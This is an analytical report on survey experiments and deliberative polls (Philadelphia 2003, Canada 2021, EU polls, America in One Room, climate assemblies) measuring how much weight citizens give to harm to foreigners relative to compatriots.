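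These majorities don't show that people gave foreigners equal weight. As with cash for the poor, even someone with a low w should favour sharing if the help does much more good abroad. If a first dose there prevents ten times as much illness and death as a booster at home, anyone with a w above 0.1 should prefer to share. Sharing can also protect people at home, since fewer infections abroad mean fewer new variants arriving, so even someone with a w of zero could favour it. Some of the 33 per cent, meanwhile, may simply have wanted a booster for themselves. All of these people were giving their first reactions, unlike a Canadian sample that deliberated about vaccine sharing.

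### Two million deaths and 100,000

The approval rule gives twice as many victims twice the weight, but people's concern often grows much more slowly than the number of victims. Slovic and colleagues call this psychic numbing and connect it with prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk in which each additional loss feels smaller than the one before.

In the Iran experiment, respondents were randomly split into two groups. One could choose a strike that killed 100,000 civilians, and the other a strike that killed 2 million. Across all versions of the story, an average of 31.6 per cent of the first group chose the strike, compared with 27.6 per cent of the second, so a death toll twenty times as high reduced support by only four percentage points.

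Numbing is only one possible reason. People who would never use a nuclear weapon, and people who want to punish Iran whatever the consequences, will answer the same way at either number. Respondents who were weighing lives should react most when many soldiers are at risk, and the gap did widen to 14 points when the ground war would kill 40,000 soldiers.

In the next step of the experiment, everyone chose again, this time among the ground war and both strikes. Of those who had first seen the smaller strike, 32.2 per cent now chose one of the two strikes. Of those who had first seen the larger, 40.0 per cent did, and nearly all of them picked the smaller one. Switching to the smaller strike can be consistent, because someone with a w of 0.1 should refuse to kill 2 million people to save 20,000 soldiers but should agree to kill 100,000. But both groups ended up with the same three options, and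 chance had decided which strike they saw first, so the gap of eight points suggests that 100,000 deaths seemed more acceptable to people who had just been thinking about 2 million. The order in which a panel hears its options could have the same effect.

In other experiments, people pay more attention to the number of deaths. Johns and Davies found that civilian deaths reduced support for military strikes by a moderate but consistent amount in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that the number of dead mattered more than humanising descriptions of them. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, had Americans judge strikes that differed in several respects at once. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents favoured strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when these were less likely to succeed. Experiments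 like this usually show two options side by side, which makes a large number easier to judge than it is alone.

It is less clear whether people are more numb to additional deaths among foreigners than among compatriots. A fair test would describe the same accident at home and abroad, with both small and large death tolls, but none of these experiments did that. The Iran study varied the number of soldiers' deaths on one side and civilian deaths on the other, by different multiples.

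Even if panellists are equally numb to large numbers of victims at home and abroad, this could still disadvantage foreigners when most of the victims live abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that a panellist's concern for each group grows with the square root of its size. In the Kori-3 simulation, 9.7 million people are displaced abroad, 1.8 times as many as the 5.4 million displaced in South Korea, but the panellist would feel only 1.34 times as much concern for them. The panellist would act as if w were about 0.75, even though they care equally about every individual. If the briefing paper gave one total of 15.1 million, this distortion would disappear.

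### Causing harm and allowing it

Withholding a vaccine leaves people exposed to a danger they already faced, whereas building a reactor creates a new one. If people object more strongly to causing harm abroad than to failing to prevent it, the vaccine surveys would understate how much weight a panel gives to fallout in other countries.

At face value, the surveys suggest the opposite. Half or more of the respondents in several war experiments would kill foreigners to save fewer compatriots, while more Germans wanted to send vaccines abroad than to keep them. But one person could make both choices with the same w, the weight given to a foreign life relative to a compatriot's. Someone with a w of 0.15 would kill 100,000 foreigners to save 20,000 soldiers, because those deaths would count as only 15,000, and would also send a vaccine dose abroad if it did ten times as much good there. The war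 scenarios also don't offer a choice between acting and standing by, because a president who rejects the bomb sends soldiers to their deaths in an invasion.

The 2014 experiments did compare deliberate with accidental killing. Respondents could choose a larger airstrike that was more likely to destroy the target but would kill 500 villagers instead of 20. Nearly two thirds preferred it even when told that the military would target villagers' homes on purpose, as a warning to other villages. Support was no lower than when the deaths were a side effect. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Bai and colleagues, in which almost everyone endorsed, in principle, equal concern about harm to foreigners. Enmity may explain the difference, since the villagers in this comparison were on the Taliban's side.

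To isolate the effect of causing harm, a study would need four versions of one story set in peacetime. A government either releases a pollutant that kills 1,000 people or declines to pay to stop a natural leak that kills the same number, and the victims live either at home or abroad. If respondents favour compatriots less in the pollution versions than in the leak versions, they discount foreign deaths less when the government causes them. The war and vaccine studies don't vary nationality and causation together, so they don't show whether a panel would treat fallout over Fukuoka more like an airstrike or a withheld vaccine.

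## What happened when national samples deliberated about foreign aid and foreign policy?

Two national Deliberative Polls on foreign policy differed in whether deliberation increased support for helping people abroad. In January 2003, Americans became far more willing to fight hunger and AIDS in other countries and to pay for foreign aid after a weekend discussing their country's role in the world. In the spring of 2021, Canadians discussed whether to send COVID-19 vaccines to poor countries while their own vaccination campaign was only beginning, and their average answer didn't change. Both polls were mostly about giving help rather than harm that the home country causes, so their results are more relevant to decisions about aid than to decisions about a reactor.

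### Philadelphia, January 2003

The 343 Americans each completed a 40-minute telephone interview first. Their discussions in Philadelphia covered military intervention, democracy, trade, poverty, AIDS and the environment. The experts came from organizations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the campaign group Peace Action. The United States was close to war with Iraq, and the prospect of war seems to have taken up much of the discussion.

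Two of the questions made people choose between spending at home and abroad. One, quoted in Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar's *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2004), asked whether the United States, "as a global leader", should spend more to fight world hunger or concentrate on problems at home first. The other asked the same about AIDS in developing countries. The share choosing problems at home fell from 53 to 29 per cent for hunger and from 50 to 20 per cent for AIDS, while support for more foreign aid rose from 20 to 53 per cent. All three changes were statistically significant, according to PBS NewsHour's *Shifts in Public Opinion During the Deliberative Poll* (2003). The phrase "global leader" may have nudged people towards spending abroad, but they heard it both before and after deliberating, so it can't easily explain the shift.

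The share of participants who knew the size of the aid budget had also risen, from 19 to 64 per cent. To test whether learning drove the changes of opinion, Luskin and colleagues used two measures to predict how far each participant moved. These were how many of eleven factual questions the participant answered correctly at the end, and how far the participant's initial opinion was from those of the rest of the small group. On aid spending, the model predicted that someone with every answer right would move further towards more aid than someone with every answer wrong, by nearly half the length of the scale. On fighting poverty and disease, a measure that includes the hunger and AIDS choices, the same difference in knowledge predicted a move of only 3 per cent of the scale, which could easily be due to chance.

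The two shifts may therefore have had different causes. The shift on aid probably owes much to the corrected belief about the budget. The shift on hunger and AIDS is more likely to reflect a real change in concern, but the quiz was a poor test of that. Only one of its questions, on how many adults have HIV or AIDS in the worst-affected African countries, was about conditions in poor countries. The share answering it correctly rose from 54 to 68 per cent. Someone who came to think that the epidemic was larger than they had realised, or that medicine was cheaper, could switch sides without any change in w.

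The effect of the weekend itself is also uncertain. Brady and colleagues found that participants began following foreign news more closely once they knew they would take part, so some of the change probably happened before they reached Philadelphia. The control group there was a separate sample surveyed only once, around the end of the weekend. Participants were clearly more willing than these controls to fight poverty and disease. But the controls never answered the question about aid spending, so the best-known result, the jump in support for aid, has no comparison group in Philadelphia.

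### The same questions online

A parallel online poll did have a control group that answered the questionnaire both before and after. The control group and the poll's 280 deliberators came from the same market research company's panel. The deliberators talked by voice in 15 moderated groups, for an hour twice a week over four weeks. They used the same briefing papers as the Philadelphia participants, and the organisers gave a computer to anyone who lacked one. Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* gives the size of the control group as 303, while Luskin and colleagues give 219.

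The share of deliberators who gave priority to food and medical help for poor countries rose from 51 to 67 per cent, and the share who gave priority to reducing world poverty rose from 50 to 60 per cent. The deliberators and the controls had the same news about Iraq over the same weeks, and both groups answered the same questions twice. If the two groups started out alike, neither the news nor the practice in answering can explain why their later answers differed, so deliberation is the remaining explanation.

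Luskin and colleagues combined related questions into scales from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more support. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Attitude | Philadelphia, before → after | Online, before → after | Online deliberators minus controls, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on foreign aid | 0.48 → 0.72* | 0.31 → 0.41* | 0.13* |
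| Fighting poverty and disease | 0.59 → 0.68* | 0.45 → 0.48* | 0.05* |
| Protecting human rights abroad | 0.70 → 0.73* | 0.58 → 0.63* | 0.05* |
| Rejecting "just stay home" | 0.74 → 0.85* | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Security against terrorism and weapons | 0.80 → 0.82* | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.02 |

Deliberation therefore raised support for aid, but only modestly online. On the aid question, 0 meant cutting spending, 0.5 keeping it the same and 1 increasing it. The online deliberators' average of 0.41 after four weeks of discussion means that more of them still wanted to cut aid than to increase it. In Philadelphia, the averages imply that the share who wanted cuts fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

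The two samples also started far apart. On poverty and disease, the Philadelphia participants scored 0.14 higher than the online ones before any discussion, which is more than deliberation added in either poll. The organisers recruited the two samples differently, and people may give more generous answers to a telephone interviewer than on a screen. This gap makes the absolute level of support in a poll like this less reliable than the change after deliberation.

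### Kindness or engagement?

Fishkin said the online participants had come to look a bit more like "citizens of the world". But support also rose in 2003 for goals other than helping foreigners. In Philadelphia, the share giving high priority to aiding the interests of American business abroad rose from 45 to 58 per cent. Aid to poor countries gained only 7 points, from 79 to 86 per cent, though it had less room to rise. Preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction rose from 83 to 91 per cent and fighting terrorism from 82 to 90, according to PBS NewsHour.

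Participants could rate everything a high priority, so raising one of these goals did not require lowering another. More of them evidently came to believe that events abroad are America's business, whether for reasons of profit, safety or sympathy. The share disagreeing that the country would be better off if it "just stayed home" rose from 63 to 86 per cent. Someone with a w of zero could have changed their answer in the same way after concluding that poverty breeds terrorism or that foreign markets create jobs.

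Greater engagement came with less willingness to use force unilaterally. Support for unilateral action against terrorism fell from 67 to 52 per cent. Only 37 per cent of participants, compared with 46 per cent of the control group, would support invading Iraq if the evidence of weapons convinced the United States but not the UN Security Council. Some who opposed invading may have been thinking of Iraqi civilians, but the question didn't mention casualties, and worries about allies or legality would lead to the same answer.

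Engagement can't be the whole explanation either. The hunger and AIDS questions had "problems at home" as the alternative, and far fewer people chose it after deliberating. Online, support for aid and for fighting poverty rose by a statistically significant amount, though the change on poverty was small, while the security and "stay home" measures barely changed. That pattern looks more like a specific concern for poor people, or new beliefs about them, than a general interest in foreign affairs.

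### Canada, spring 2021

The Canadian poll took place during the pandemic's third wave. YouGov, a polling company, surveyed 3,897 adults, and the final sample was 444 people who deliberated and 300 controls who answered twice. The deliberators met by video in 39 small groups, without a human moderator, for a total of eight to twelve hours. In *Foreign Policy by Canadians*, Fishkin explains that software managed the queue to speak, limited each contribution to 45 seconds and prompted the groups to consider both sides. Participants scored 33 proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour) before and after the deliberations.

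Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *La politique étrangère selon le peuple canadien* that support for a proposal that Canada provide COVID-19 vaccines to poor countries while distributing them at home rose from 53 to 56 per cent after deliberation. Opposition also rose, from 27 to 29 per cent, as fewer people had no opinion. The average score fell from 5.99 to 5.96, and the control group's average fell by the same amount. The proposal ranked last of 33 both before and after deliberation.

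The p-value for this change was 0.89, meaning that a change at least this large would turn up 89 per cent of the time if opinion hadn't moved. That implies a margin of error of a little under half a point on the ten-point scale. The poll would almost certainly have detected a shift as large as the one in Philadelphia on poverty and disease, which would be 0.9 points on this scale. It might have missed a shift of 0.3 points, the size found in the online poll.

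The discussions show why some people hesitated. One participant thought Canada had a responsibility to countries that couldn't afford vaccines, and added that Canadians' own safety depended partly on vaccinating everyone. Another also wanted to help, but suggested finding out how many Canadians wanted a dose, vaccinating all of them first and giving away what was left.

Canadians also rated the statement that helping poor countries recover from COVID-19 would help Canada and the rest of the world recover faster. Agreement rose from 59 to 65 per cent when the statement was about public health and from 57 to 63 per cent when it was about the economy. Neither change in the average score was significant (p = 0.33 for both), and part of the rise in agreement came from people who had previously given no opinion. The statement is a claim about consequences, so a person who cares only about Canada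 can agree with it. If such a person then favoured sending help, their effective weight on foreign harm would look higher than their actual concern.

### Less enthusiasm for leading the world

Deliberation lowered the Canadians' support for most of the proposals they discussed. Average scores fell for 26 of the 33, and 12 of these falls were statistically significant. Support rose significantly for only one proposal, a domestic one about embracing digital innovation as the main source of economic growth. In the control group, support did not change significantly for any proposal. The table shows the proposals most relevant here, with Fishkin and colleagues' p-values.

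| Proposal: Canada should… | In favour (%) | Average score | p-value | Change among controls | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold its companies abroad to Canadian human rights standards | 89 → 89 | 8.78 → 8.80 | 0.92 | −0.07 | 2 → 1 |
| hold its companies abroad to Canadian environmental standards | 83 → 88 | 8.31 → 8.51 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 12 → 4 |
| raise funding for goals such as global health equality to the G7 average | 67 → 68 | 7.18 → 7.17 | 0.95 | −0.31 | 26 → 22 |
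| send vaccines to poor countries alongside distribution at home | 53 → 56 | 5.99 → 5.96 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 33 → 33 |
| pay higher dues to the World Health Organization | 67 → 64 | 7.17 → 6.71 | 0.03 | −0.19 | 28 → 28 |
| help build an alliance of liberal democracies | 71 → 69 | 7.82 → 7.42 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 17 → 19 |
| lead a global effort to end the use of chemical weapons | 81 → 73 | 8.41 → 7.53 | below 0.001 | −0.27 | 8 → 16 |
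| have a global health strategy led by an ambassador | 66 → 52 | 7.17 → 6.18 | below 0.001 | −0.09 | 27 → 31 |
| expand its embassies | 68 → 58 | 7.19 → 6.12 | below 0.001 | −0.02 | 25 → 32 |

The falls in support for the proposals on embassies, the health ambassador and chemical weapons are the most reliable. With 33 proposals, one or two would probably pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. Support for higher World Health Organization dues and the democratic alliance also fell slightly in the control group, and a rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the extra fall among deliberators could be due to chance.

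Some of the averages could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, because they include only people who gave a score, and many had no opinion at first. For a proposal to restore Canada's early-warning network for outbreaks, the share without an opinion dropped from 22 to 10 per cent. Support and opposition both rose, but the average still fell significantly, from 7.9 to 7.5, probably because the people who had newly formed an opinion were lukewarm.

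The new ranking only partly supports Fishkin and colleagues' view that participants turned towards proposals that benefit Canada. Food security for Canadians climbed from sixth to third place, and job training from thirteenth to ninth. But the average score for job training fell slightly, and the proposal climbed only because others fell further. Environmental standards for Canadian companies abroad climbed eight places, while laws against foreign interference in Canada's own elections dropped from third to eleventh. Support for paying off the pandemic deficit before seeking more international influence also fell, from 72 to 67 per cent (p = 0.06), whereas a turn inward should have raised it.

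Participants gave several reasons for their doubts. A speaker in one group called new embassies a waste of money that Canada needed for its own citizens, which is a straightforward preference for compatriots. Others thought an ambassador for global health would only enlarge the bureaucracy. Support for helping other countries diversify their leadership also fell, from 64 to 59 per cent (p = 0.02). Some participants asked what right Canada had to impose its values, an objection that people may raise even if they care a great deal about foreigners.

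*Conclusions et implications* (2021), by the Canadian Partnership for Women and Children's Health (CanSFE), one of the organisers, describes participants as more interested in results than in institutions. The table fits that description fairly well. Support for the ambassador and the embassies dropped sharply, but support for funding global health stayed at about two thirds.

The standards for companies come closest, in either poll, to a question about causing harm abroad. They ranked first and fourth, while sending vaccines ranked last. This fits people who behave like Anthoff and Tol's "good neighbour", who counts the damage he does to foreigners in full but feels less obliged to help them. It also fits people who prefer that someone else pay, because companies would bear most of the cost of higher standards. Neither poll varied who would pay, so the results can't distinguish between the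 two explanations.

### Why the Americans moved and the Canadians didn't

The American participants started out very wrong about their country's aid budget, and the share who knew the right answer rose by 45 percentage points. The closest question in the Canadian quiz was about how much of their national income rich countries have agreed to give in aid, and correct answers rose only from 20 to 30 per cent. Participants could also know that target without knowing how much Canada spends. The Canadian quiz had no question about vaccines, so we can't tell from it whether participants held mistaken beliefs about vaccine supply that a briefing could have corrected.

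Misinformation about the budget doesn't obviously explain the American shift on hunger and AIDS, however, since knowledge predicted it so weakly. It may matter more that nobody in Philadelphia had to name a domestic programme that would lose money if the country spent more on hunger abroad. By contrast, a vaccine dose sent abroad in March 2021 was one that a participant's parents might be waiting for. Several provinces were back in lockdown, and half of the participants said the pandemic had hurt their family financially.

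Because doses were scarce, the Canadian question was also a stricter test of w than the German vaccine survey that autumn, in which the alternative to sending a dose abroad was using it as a booster. If a first dose does the same good in either country, anyone with a w below 1 should want to vaccinate compatriots first, but even a low w can be enough to favour giving up a booster. Canadians could therefore have had the same w as Germans and still been more reluctant to send doses abroad. However, the proposal didn't specify how many doses Canada would send, so a person could support it while imagining a token shipment.

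Support for sharing clearly depends on how the question is worded. In April 2021, while the Canadian poll was finishing, UNICEF Canada's *Canadians want to see equitable distribution of vaccines globally* (2021) reported that 85 per cent of Canadians thought it important to distribute vaccines fairly to all countries, but the question didn't mention any delay at home. Opinion can still shift when a question sets needs at home against needs abroad. The American hunger and AIDS questions did this explicitly and produced some of the largest changes in either poll.

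The format differed too. The Philadelphia participants spent a weekend together with trained moderators, while the Canadians spoke in turns of 45 seconds on video. The online poll of 2003 covered the same issues in the same season as the Philadelphia meeting but produced smaller changes. The American and Canadian polls differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

Ordinary surveys from the following winter, when Canada had a steady supply of vaccines, give some indication of how timing affected opinion. Global News' *Canadians show 'significant' shift on sending COVID vaccines to other countries* describes an Angus Reid Institute poll in which 46 per cent thought it was time to concentrate on people in less wealthy countries and 39 per cent disagreed, the first time the institute had found more people in favour than against. None of these respondents had deliberated,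 so the end of scarcity may have shifted opinion in a way that eight to twelve hours of discussion hadn't. But cost still mattered. In Ipsos' *Willing to Share?* (2022), 77 per cent of Canadians agreed that their government should donate vaccines now that it had an ongoing supply, but only three in ten supported spending more to buy them for developing countries.

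## Does deliberation usually make opinion more cosmopolitan?

Deliberation probably makes opinion slightly more cosmopolitan on average, but there are clear exceptions. The American poll of 2003 moved opinion towards helping other countries and the Canadian poll of 2021 mostly didn't, so those two can't settle the question. The study usually cited as evidence of a general shift is weak. In it, Gastil and colleagues pooled 65 survey statements from Deliberative Polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark.

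### The 65 statements

Gastil and colleagues trained coders for two weeks without telling them the hypotheses. Three coders rated how cosmopolitan each statement was, from −2 to 2. The researchers then compared these ratings with the change in each statement's support during the poll. A rise from 36 to 51 per cent counted as a change of +15.

The correlation between a statement's cosmopolitan rating and the change in support for it was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The rating is therefore associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in opinion change (0.21 squared). If you picked two of the statements at random and guessed that the more cosmopolitan one gained more support, you would be right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship.

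Even this small tendency might be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.04 is one-tailed, so it counts only shifts in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, and the correlation's 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −0.04 to 0.43. These calculations also treat the 65 statements as independent, but some are near opposites, such as one that puts renewable energy ahead of fossil fuel plants and another that does the reverse.

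The main flaw is the selection of statements. The Stanford centre that oversees Deliberative Polls had published only those on which opinion had changed significantly, and Gastil and colleagues acknowledge that they had no others to use. Their study can therefore suggest the direction of changes in opinion, but not their frequency. The Canadian proposal to share vaccines would have been excluded because its average score barely changed. Leaving out small changes also tends to make a correlation look larger than it is.

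The researchers later sorted the statements into 25 factual statements, 19 opinions and 21 policy recommendations. Among the factual statements, the correlation with cosmopolitanism rose to 0.43 (one-tailed p = 0.02), which would make the guess right about 64 per cent of the time. They found no comparable correlation among the policy recommendations, though with 21 items they could have detected only a large effect. One of the factual statements was that free trade creates jobs because the country can sell more abroad. Someone could come to believe that without caring any more about foreigners.

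Most of the statements have little to do with foreigners. By a rough count, 22 of the 65 concern other countries, and 12 of those are about the European Union or the euro. One mentions foreign aid, but none is about how much weight to give harm to people abroad.

### Two Europe-wide polls

In October 2007, 362 people from all 27 EU countries spent a weekend in Brussels discussing the EU's future, including whether to admit more members. *Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement* (Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues, 2009) reports the participants' answers at the first interview, on arrival and at the end of the weekend. The questions were about admitting countries that met all the conditions for joining. A score of 1 is full support and 0.5 is neutral.

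| The EU should admit… | First interview | On arrival | After the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| more countries in general | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| Turkey | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| Ukraine | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.581 |
| Croatia | not asked | 0.648 | 0.642 |

Support fell significantly between the first interview and the end on all three questions asked both times. But on Ukraine and on enlargement in general, nearly all the fall came before participants reached Brussels. Luskin and colleagues think this was because participants had started following the news and talking about the issues. As in 2003, the format may also have mattered, since most people gave their first answers by telephone and their later ones on a form. Luskin and colleagues don't compare these changes with a control group, which might have separated the two explanations.

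The only clear drop in support caused by the weekend itself was for admitting Turkey. Participants who came to think that a Muslim country would make the EU too diverse turned against Turkish membership, while those who came to place more value on helping people elsewhere in the world turned towards it. In the discussions, 35 of 50 statements about cultural or other differences described a candidate country as too different.

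Self-interest probably mattered too. Participants from the newer member states lowered their support for enlargement in general by 0.17, compared with 0.03 among those from older members. Luskin and colleagues suspect that some of them realised they would have to share EU money with countries that joined later. Although support for enlargement fell, the same event tended to increase understanding and respect between nationalities within the EU.

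A second Europe-wide poll, held shortly before the European elections of June 2009, had the opposite result. Its 348 participants spent three days discussing climate change and immigration from outside the EU. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, combined twelve questions into a 0-to-10 index of support for immigration. The participants' average rose from 5.47 at the first interview to 5.79 two months after the elections, while the average of 729 controls barely changed, from 5.08 to 5.10. After adjusting for age, education, ideology and other differences, Sanders estimated the effect at 0.38 points.

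The shift is real but small. Only a quarter of the participants' rise happened during the event, while about another quarter came before it and nearly half came in the weeks afterwards. Sanders tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, and found none satisfactory.

The event also seems to have affected people differently depending on what they already thought. Smets and Isernia found in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change* that it made participants' views on immigration match their prior leanings more closely, but made their views on climate and the EU more nuanced. The higher average therefore doesn't show that the discussions won over people hostile to immigrants.

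### America in One Room

The clearest shift after 2003 was in Dallas, where 523 registered American voters met for a long weekend in September 2019. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, foreign policy and three domestic topics. A control group of 844 answered the same questions twice, and their answers changed little. The percentages in favour come from the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*.

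| Proposal | All participants | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 37 → 22 | 66 → 34 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 45 → 25 | 79 → 40 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers in industries that need them | 60 → 80 | 31 → 66 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact | 47 → 74 | 23 → 62 |
| Promote democracy and human rights abroad with diplomacy and money | 59 → 72 | 43 → 62 |

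Republicans accounted for much of the movement, but Democrats did not move toward the middle on the refugee question. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) show that Democrats, who already opposed accepting fewer refugees, became still more opposed. Their average score for the proposal fell from 3.30 to 2.39 out of 10.

It fits better on aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America, the item most like the 2003 aid questions. Republicans' average rose from 3.77 to 4.73, which still left them slightly opposed. Democrats' average fell from 7.45 to 7.19, a change that could easily be due to chance.

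It is hard to say how much of this reflects a higher w. People who care only about the United States can still favor trade pacts, visas for industries that need workers, and aid to Central America if they think the aid will reduce migration. The refugee result is harder to explain by national interest, but participants may simply have learned that refugees cost less or cause fewer problems than they had assumed.

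Newer analyses of multiple polls have not tested whether deliberation makes opinion more cosmopolitan. Han, Fishkin and Luskin reviewed 22 Deliberative Polls in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* and found that average opinion usually changes significantly, but they tried to explain the size of the change rather than its direction. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used two online polls with nearly 7,900 participants across 32 countries to measure how much deliberation changes who agrees with whom. Someone could test for a cosmopolitan lean fairly easily by having blind coders rate every question from the 22 polls, including those on which opinion did not change.

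### Do organisers tilt the result?

Some people on both the right and the left are suspicious of deliberation. Gastil and colleagues quote the American legal scholar Posner, who wrote in 2004 that many advocates of deliberation seemed to want particular policies and that he sensed a power grab by articulate people. In 2010 the economist Dean Baker dismissed budget forums that had a prominent conservative funder as a propaganda exercise. Organisers could influence the outcome through their choice of participants, briefing papers, experts or questions.

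Some of the European polls seem to have drawn sympathetic participants. In the 2009 poll, which the EU paid for, participants were more favourable to immigration than the controls from the start. EurActiv reported that support for the Greens rose from 8 to 18 per cent during the poll, while support for the centre-right European People's Party fell from 40 to 30. openDemocracy's *Points for comparison* noted that participants in the 2007 poll from the older member states seemed keener on Turkish entry than Europeans in general. A sympathetic sample can't by itself explain a change of opinion, but sympathetic people may be readier to accept arguments for going further.

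On the other hand, participants in the 2007 poll became less supportive of enlargement, which was probably not the result the organisers wanted. European Sources Online describes Notre Europe, which ran the poll, as a pro-EU think-tank and lists the European Commission among the sponsors. In Dallas, experts with opposing views checked the briefing papers, and more than 90 per cent of both participants overall and Republicans strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Support there also fell for left-wing proposals, from 54 to 39 per cent for a $15 minimum wage and from 43 to 13 per cent for giving every newborn a government bond. In the study of 65 statements, how liberal a statement was had almost no correlation with opinion change (0.02).

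These replies answer the charge of left-wing bias quite well but the charge of cosmopolitan bias less well, because a committee can balance Democrats and Republicans without balancing people who put their country first and people who don't. Experts from both parties may favour trade and alliances more than voters do.

Even a balanced briefing can shift opinion. If two thirds of Republicans want fewer refugees and mostly talk to each other, giving each side half the pages exposes them to far more opposing argument than usual. It seems wrong to call that a bias, since deliberation is meant to let people hear the other side. Gastil and colleagues also suggest that some conservative principles are uncomfortable to voice in a diverse group. This could tilt a discussion unintentionally, although participants give their final answers in private.

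Organisers could test whether the briefing slants the results by having committed nationalists write it for a random half of the groups and committed cosmopolitans write it for the rest, with the same fact-checkers for both. If opinion moved the same way in both halves, the briefing would be an unlikely cause.

### Votes for foreign residents

The best evidence against a general cosmopolitan shift concerns foreigners who live in the country. For *Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos* (2024), Maier and Bächtiger asked 286 Germans in autumn 2020 whether non-citizens who had lived in Germany for at least five years should be able to vote. The average answer was sceptical, at 41 on a scale from 0 to 100.

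The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. One read three arguments for the change and three against. Another read the same arguments and also wrote replies to two comments, one on each side, that appeared to come from other participants. The control group read a neutral text about German elections.

People who had replied to the comments ended up about 3 points less favourable than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for other characteristics, the difference was about 5 points and statistically significant. The estimates imply that the change depended on where people started, with a drop of about 7.5 points for someone who began at 0 and a rise of about 3.5 for someone who began at 100. Among initial sceptics, 37 per cent of those who replied became more negative, compared with 24 per cent of the control group.

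All three groups also listed arguments for and against letting foreigners vote. Among people who had replied to comments, 29 per cent of the arguments were about shared values, language or culture, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. Another 10 per cent were about equal rights and democracy, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Many participants thought foreigners should become citizens first, or should vote only if they spoke German, knew the political system and meant to stay. Maier and Bächtiger call this communitarian deliberation, in which people judge a reason by the values of their own community. The people who had replied to comments also gave more arguments than the control group, so a lack of thought is unlikely to explain these results.

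This was a very limited form of deliberation, because participants didn't talk to each other. Just reading the arguments lowered support almost as much as reading and replying to them. But an earlier experiment in which university students discussed the same question face to face for two hours didn't increase support either, even though students tend to be more left-wing than the public.

### Foreigners at home and abroad

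Most of the German objections were about the terms for joining a political community, and they don't apply to harm abroad. A family in Fukuoka doesn't need to speak Korean or pay Korean taxes to have a claim to protection from radioactive fallout. Someone with a w of 1 can consistently refuse foreigners the vote while believing that their lives count as much as anyone's. Participants considering Turkey in 2007 were likewise deciding whether to share money and power with the country, not whether to harm people there.

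Citizens also have reasons to favour foreign residents that don't apply to people abroad. Foreign residents work, pay taxes and obey the country's laws, and citizens meet them. Some Germans argued for giving them the vote on these grounds, saying it was unfair to exclude people whose lives were in Germany. A panel that grew kinder to immigrants for such reasons might be no more concerned about people it would never meet.

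German opinion suggests that people treat the two cases differently. In 2020, German respondents rated voting rights for foreign residents at 41 out of 100. In the YouGov survey about a year later, more Germans wanted to send vaccines to poorer countries than to keep them for boosters. The samples and questions differ, but people can evidently be reluctant to share political power with foreigners and still be willing to protect their lives.

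## Do national climate assemblies count the damage done abroad?

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so citizens who advise on their own country's emissions are also deciding about harm to foreigners, as a panel on advanced AI might be. A United Nations special rapporteur says climate change most affects the countries and people least responsible for it. A rich country's emissions therefore probably do much more harm abroad (F) than at home (H).

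France, the United Kingdom and Germany each held a national citizens' assembly on climate policy between 2019 and 2021. Large majorities backed measures on emissions abroad when these came to a vote. But most of the measures would also have protected people at home, so it's hard to infer from the results how much weight members gave to harm in other countries. In the most informative vote, held in Germany, 73 per cent supported spending money on climate damage around the world.

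### What the organisers asked

Six House of Commons committees asked 108 people how the UK should reach net zero, where it removes as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits, by 2050. Parliament had already set the date, so the committees asked only how to meet it. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* describes their six weekends of meetings between January and May 2020.

The French assembly, the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, had 150 members and lasted nine months. According to its final report (2020), it was asked how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 while respecting social justice.

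The campaign group BürgerBegehren Klimaschutz ran the German assembly, whose 160 members met online in 12 sessions. According to Bürgerrat Klima's *Unsere Empfehlungen für die deutsche Klimapolitik* (2021), they were asked how Germany could meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, while taking social, economic and ecological concerns into account. They were also supposed to look for recommendations with the largest possible effect in Germany and in other countries. Neither the British nor the French question mentioned other countries.

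| | France, 2019–20 | United Kingdom, 2020 | Germany, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the question | 40% cut by 2030 | net zero by 2050 | goals of the Paris Agreement |
| Fairness | social justice, especially for the poorest citizens | mostly between people in the UK | "socially just" and "globally just" as separate principles |
| Emissions abroad | 97.9% for proposals including a European carbon tax at the border | 92% for not pushing emissions elsewhere | no animal feed from land cleared abroad |
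| Money | border tax revenue to be spent in France | no proposal on damage abroad under "international action" | 73% for spending some carbon revenue on damage worldwide |

### Who spoke to the members

The first nine speakers at the British assembly, who introduced climate change and the ethical questions it raises, all came from British organisations, including universities, the government's climate advisers and Wellcome, a health research charity. Climate Assembly UK lists the 19 people on the advisory panel, who could suggest other speakers and comment on the briefings. They came from business groups, a farmers' union, Greenpeace and several think-tanks, but none from an overseas aid charity. One of the 12 academic advisers was a professor of climate and social justice.

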